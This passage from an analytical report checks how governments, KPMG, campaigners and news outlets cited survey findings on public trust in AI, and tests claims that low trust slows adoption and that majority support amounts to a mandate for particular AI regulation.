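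New Zealand's government did not use the surveys in its national strategy, although the country snapshot was available. *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the business ministry (MBIE) in July 2025, relies mainly on research about companies and workers. It cites a survey by the technology company Datacom, in which 43% of businesses not using AI blamed a lack of expertise, and a poll in which only 34% of workers could clearly explain what AI is. The ministry wants businesses to adopt AI with confidence under "light-touch" rules. It lists the obstacles as uncertainty about regulation, perceived complexity and risk, poor understanding and a shortage of skills.

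KPMG's New Zealand firm has used the survey to make a case to the government. Its *Building a trusted intelligent government in New Zealand* opens with the findings that 81% of New Zealanders want some regulation of AI and 34% are willing to trust it. The firm argues that the state must put governance and safeguards in place before AI can succeed in public services, and offers a KPMG framework for doing so.

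## Do the citations say what the surveys found, and do the figures support the arguments?

The published criticism cited so far, by Coutinho and Potts and by Stanford HAI, is about which figures people choose and whom the surveys reached. Whether anyone has published a broader review of the citations is unconfirmed. The separate checks below compare what universities, campaigners and journalists wrote with the survey results, then test two arguments based on those results.

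### "Unwilling", "unsure" and "untrustworthy"

In the 2025 report, Gillespie and colleagues write that three in five people in advanced economies are "unwilling or unsure" about trusting AI. The University of Melbourne called more than half of people worldwide "unwilling" in its press release, counting the undecided 19% as opposed. The share who were unwilling was below half for all four descriptions of AI, ranging from 30% for healthcare AI to 39% for AI in hiring and promotion.

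The habit predates 2025. According to the University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a press release on the five-country survey, 72% of people don't trust AI. That figure probably includes the undecided. In the 2020 Australian survey, Gillespie and colleagues found 39% unwilling to trust AI in general and another 30% neutral, for a similar total of 69%. It is defensible to say that undecided people don't trust AI, but not that they are unwilling to trust it.

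The error over trustworthiness is worse because it reverses the finding. Reuters, and Knowles in IT Brief Australia, reported that 58% of people find AI untrustworthy, but Gillespie and colleagues found that 58% view AI systems as trustworthy. (The 56% in KPMG's companion report is probably the same measure for the 17 countries surveyed twice.) The mistake also hid the finding that more people consider AI trustworthy than are willing to trust it. The researchers attribute this gap to the risk people take when they trust a system by relying on its output or giving it personal data. Judging it trustworthy doesn't carry that risk.

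### "Regular" users and mistakes at work

Bailiwick Express, a Channel Islands news site, wrote that 66% of people admit to using AI regularly, without mentioning that using it "every few months" counts as regular. Many respondents must have struggled to tell that answer from "a few times a year", which does not count. Without the 15% who chose "every few months", the share of regular users falls to 51%.

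In reporting the workplace results, the University of Melbourne left out the frequency and changed the tense. It wrote that many employees "are making mistakes", but the 56% includes anyone who had ever made one. Bailiwick Express gave the British results, 54% for mistakes and 58% for unchecked output, as shares of UK employees, but only employees who use AI answered these questions.

Other answers make the 66% who have relied on unchecked output look less alarming. Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees five questions about how often they do things like verify AI output and consider a tool's limitations. About half said they do these things most of the time or always, and no more than 7% answered "never" to any of the questions. Many of the 66% must therefore usually check the output but sometimes not.

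### The election release

Australians for AI Safety said in the election release of 30 April 2025 that Australians' trust in AI had hit a record low and that half of Australians had personally experienced or seen harm from AI. The Journal of Cyber Policy reproduced the release.

The first claim is wrong on the most quoted measure. In 2020, Gillespie and colleagues found that 31% of Australians were willing to trust AI in general and 27% were willing to trust specific uses of it. Melbourne Business School gives the 2025 figure as 36%. The claim does hold for average willingness to rely on AI output, which scored 3.7 out of 7 in 2020, 3.9 in 2022 and 3.5 in 2024. Neither comparison is exact, because the 2020 survey included questions about policing and financial investment and the later one did not. Trust most likely rose a little and then fell. Calling the result a record low suggests a long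 series of surveys, but there have been only a handful.

The claim about harm has less support. Melbourne Business School reports that 37% of Australians, on average, have experienced or observed negative outcomes from AI. The equivalent worldwide figure, 43%, is the mean of the percentages for thirteen outcomes, which range from 31% for bias to 55% for loss of human interaction. If the Australian figure was calculated the same way, the share of Australians who have experienced or observed at least one of the thirteen must be higher than 37%. The campaigners may have meant that share when they said "half", or they may have taken the figure from one of the more common outcomes, but they didn't explain.

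A bigger problem, which also affects the 37%, is that Gillespie and colleagues put these questions only to people who said they had experience with the kind of AI described to them. In advanced economies, that was 55% for AI in general, 45% for generative AI, 15% for hiring and 13% for healthcare, or about a third of respondents overall. If Australia is typical, 37% of that third is roughly 12% of everyone surveyed there. Nobody asked the rest, so the survey can't show that half of Australians have experienced harm from AI, or how many have.

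Like the campaigners, Gillespie and colleagues leave out this restriction when they write in the main text that two in five people have experienced negative outcomes, though they explain it in an endnote. The restriction also applies to their finding that 73% have experienced benefits.

Australians for AI Safety also wrote that more than three-quarters want "stronger" regulation, though the 77% agreed only that regulation is needed. A later campaign release, Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*, said that 78% "demand stronger government regulation". In the survey, 78% is the share of Australians concerned about harms, so the campaigners may have mixed up the two results.

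### "Less likely to trust it than ever"

Bailiwick Express began its article by claiming that people who use AI are now less likely than ever to trust it. The direction is right, since willingness to rely on AI fell across the 17 countries surveyed twice and the average score did not rise in any of them. The steepest fall was in Japan, from 43% to 21%.

But "than ever" means "than in 2022", and the fall in trust was measured among the general public, not AI users specifically. Gillespie and colleagues report no separate trend for users, who tend to trust AI more than other people do. The closest figure is employees' trust in AI at work, which fell from 4.5 to 4.3 out of 7, and that group includes employees who never use it. The share of the public willing to rely on AI fell by nine percentage points, but the average score fell only from 4.3 to 4.0. Many people score near the middle of the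 scale, so a small shift moves many of them from willing to not willing.

### Whose average is 46%?

The 46% is an average of 47 national figures, each given equal weight, so Latvia counts for as much as India. Gillespie and colleagues mention no weighting by population in their notes on method, and the unweighted average of the national figures is 45.8%.

The 46% average for willingness to trust AI gives each country equal weight, whatever its population. Trust is 39% in the advanced economies and 57% in the emerging ones, which are 17 of the 47 countries and so have a weight of 36%. Most of the world's people live outside the advanced economies. If the emerging group had a weight of 80%, nearer to its share of world population, the average would be 0.2 × 39 + 0.8 × 57, or about 53%, and the headline would be that a narrow majority of people are willing to trust AI.

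The 53% is also an unreliable estimate of world opinion. Online panels miss people without internet access, and the researchers acknowledge that panel members in emerging economies are commonly more affluent than the general population. High earners are about twice as likely to trust AI as low earners, so the 57% for emerging economies is probably too high. If the true figure were 48%, the reweighted average would fall back to 46%. The survey also covers none of the world's poorest countries.

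### Does low trust slow adoption?

Australian ministers called low trust a handbrake on business adoption. The campaigners behind the later release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy reproduced, went further and wrote that the study shows "people won't use AI if they don't trust it". But the study found that 66% of people worldwide use AI at least every few months and 46% are willing to trust it, so at least roughly a fifth use it without being willing to trust it. In Australia the figures are 50% and 36%. Terry Flew, a University of Sydney professor who signed the campaigners' letter to ministers, was more careful, saying that people who don't trust AI "will be reluctant to use it".

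The trend also counts against the argument that low trust is a handbrake on adoption. Across the 17 countries, the share of employees who said their organisation uses AI rose from 34% to 71% between 2022 and 2024, while trust fell. Employees' own use grew most in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, and in all four the public's willingness to rely on AI fell by at least as much as the average. Falling trust didn't stop adoption, though adoption might have grown even faster if people had trusted AI more.

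Gillespie and colleagues reply that people trust AI's technical ability more than its safety. Worldwide, 65% trust it to give accurate and reliable output, while 52% consider it safe and ethical. The gap is similar in Australia (54% and 41%). Someone can sensibly use a chatbot to save time while worrying about what AI will do to society.

The researchers also found that people who trust AI use it more. The correlation is .48, so differences in trust statistically account for just under a quarter of the differences in use. In their main model, trust predicts acceptance with a weight of .43, but acceptance is an attitude, and the model doesn't predict use. In a separate model of use at work, the strongest predictor was AI literacy.

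The most direct evidence comes from the 27% of employees who never intentionally use AI at work. When asked why, 58% of them said AI was not helpful, required or used for their work, and only 12%, or about 3% of all employees, said they didn't trust it. Distrust is a more common reason in Australia, one of several advanced economies where 15–20% of non-users gave it. Since 41% of Australian employees don't use AI at work, that is between 6% and 8% of all employees there.

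These figures may miss some distrust. Another 19% of non-users worldwide said they preferred to work without AI, which could reflect distrust, and most employees don't decide whether their firm buys an AI system. Low trust probably slows adoption a little, but on this evidence, having no use for AI slows it much more.

### Is 70% support a mandate?

The leap from support to mandate began with Gillespie and colleagues. They found that 70% of people say regulation is needed, and called this "a strong public mandate for AI regulation". The figure is good evidence against the claim that the public wants AI left unregulated. India, at 48%, was the only country without a majority in favour.

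It doesn't favour any particular law, however. When Gillespie and colleagues asked who should regulate AI, most people agreed with every answer on offer:

| Who should regulate AI? | Agree (world) |
|---|---|
| International laws and regulation | 76% |
| Industry, government and existing regulators together | 71% |
| The government and/or existing regulators | 69% |
| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65% |
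| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% |

Respondents could agree with all five options and didn't have to choose between them. Charlton could defend his decision not to create a central regulator by quoting the 80% of Australians who want oversight by the government and existing regulators. Mabbott, who said Australians expected an independent body, could quote the last row of the table.

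The researchers also asked whether there is already too much regulation of AI. In advanced economies 20% agreed and 45% disagreed, which supports the case for new rules, although 35% were neutral or didn't know. In emerging economies more people agreed (38%) than disagreed (32%). In Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, most people said that regulation is needed and most also said there is too much of it. Someone can hold both views, but a government would find it hard to write a law based on them.

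The results also don't show that a new law would reassure people. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, a few months before the survey. Gillespie and colleagues found no difference between the countries it covers and other advanced economies in how adequate people think AI regulation is or how many know of any. They attribute this to timing, because the first obligations under the Act didn't apply until February 2025. That is plausible, and if it's right, the survey came too early to test whether the Act has increased trust.

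### Old answers in a new debate

The 2023 report informed the Australian debate of 2023 and 2024, but its survey was answered before ChatGPT was released. If the report was the source of the "one third" figure, the government was relying in January 2024 on answers that were more than a year old and did not cover generative AI, which by then had well over 100 million users.

Support for regulation held steady between surveys across the 17 countries, but the share of people who think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks fell from 50% to 41%, and in Brazil it fell from 71% to 44%. Australians' average score on that question dropped from 4.0 to 3.6 out of 7, and their view of the safeguards also worsened. Officials who quoted the old figures in early 2024 therefore probably understated public dissatisfaction.

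The most outdated claim is that trust had risen, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and *Public Accountant* both made. It was true of 2020 to 2022, but by 2024 Australians' willingness to rely on AI had fallen below its 2020 level.

The answers in the 2025 report are now almost two years old, and were already about 18 months old when the Canadian government built part of its strategy on them in June 2026. Newer polls ask different questions. In Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), 46% of Australians say the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. The 2025 report's best-known Australian result is the 30% who say the benefits outweigh the risks. Respondents to the 2025 report's survey could also say the two were balanced, so comparing the 30% with the 46% doesn't show a trend. Minderoo also writes that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits,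 but 46% is not a majority.
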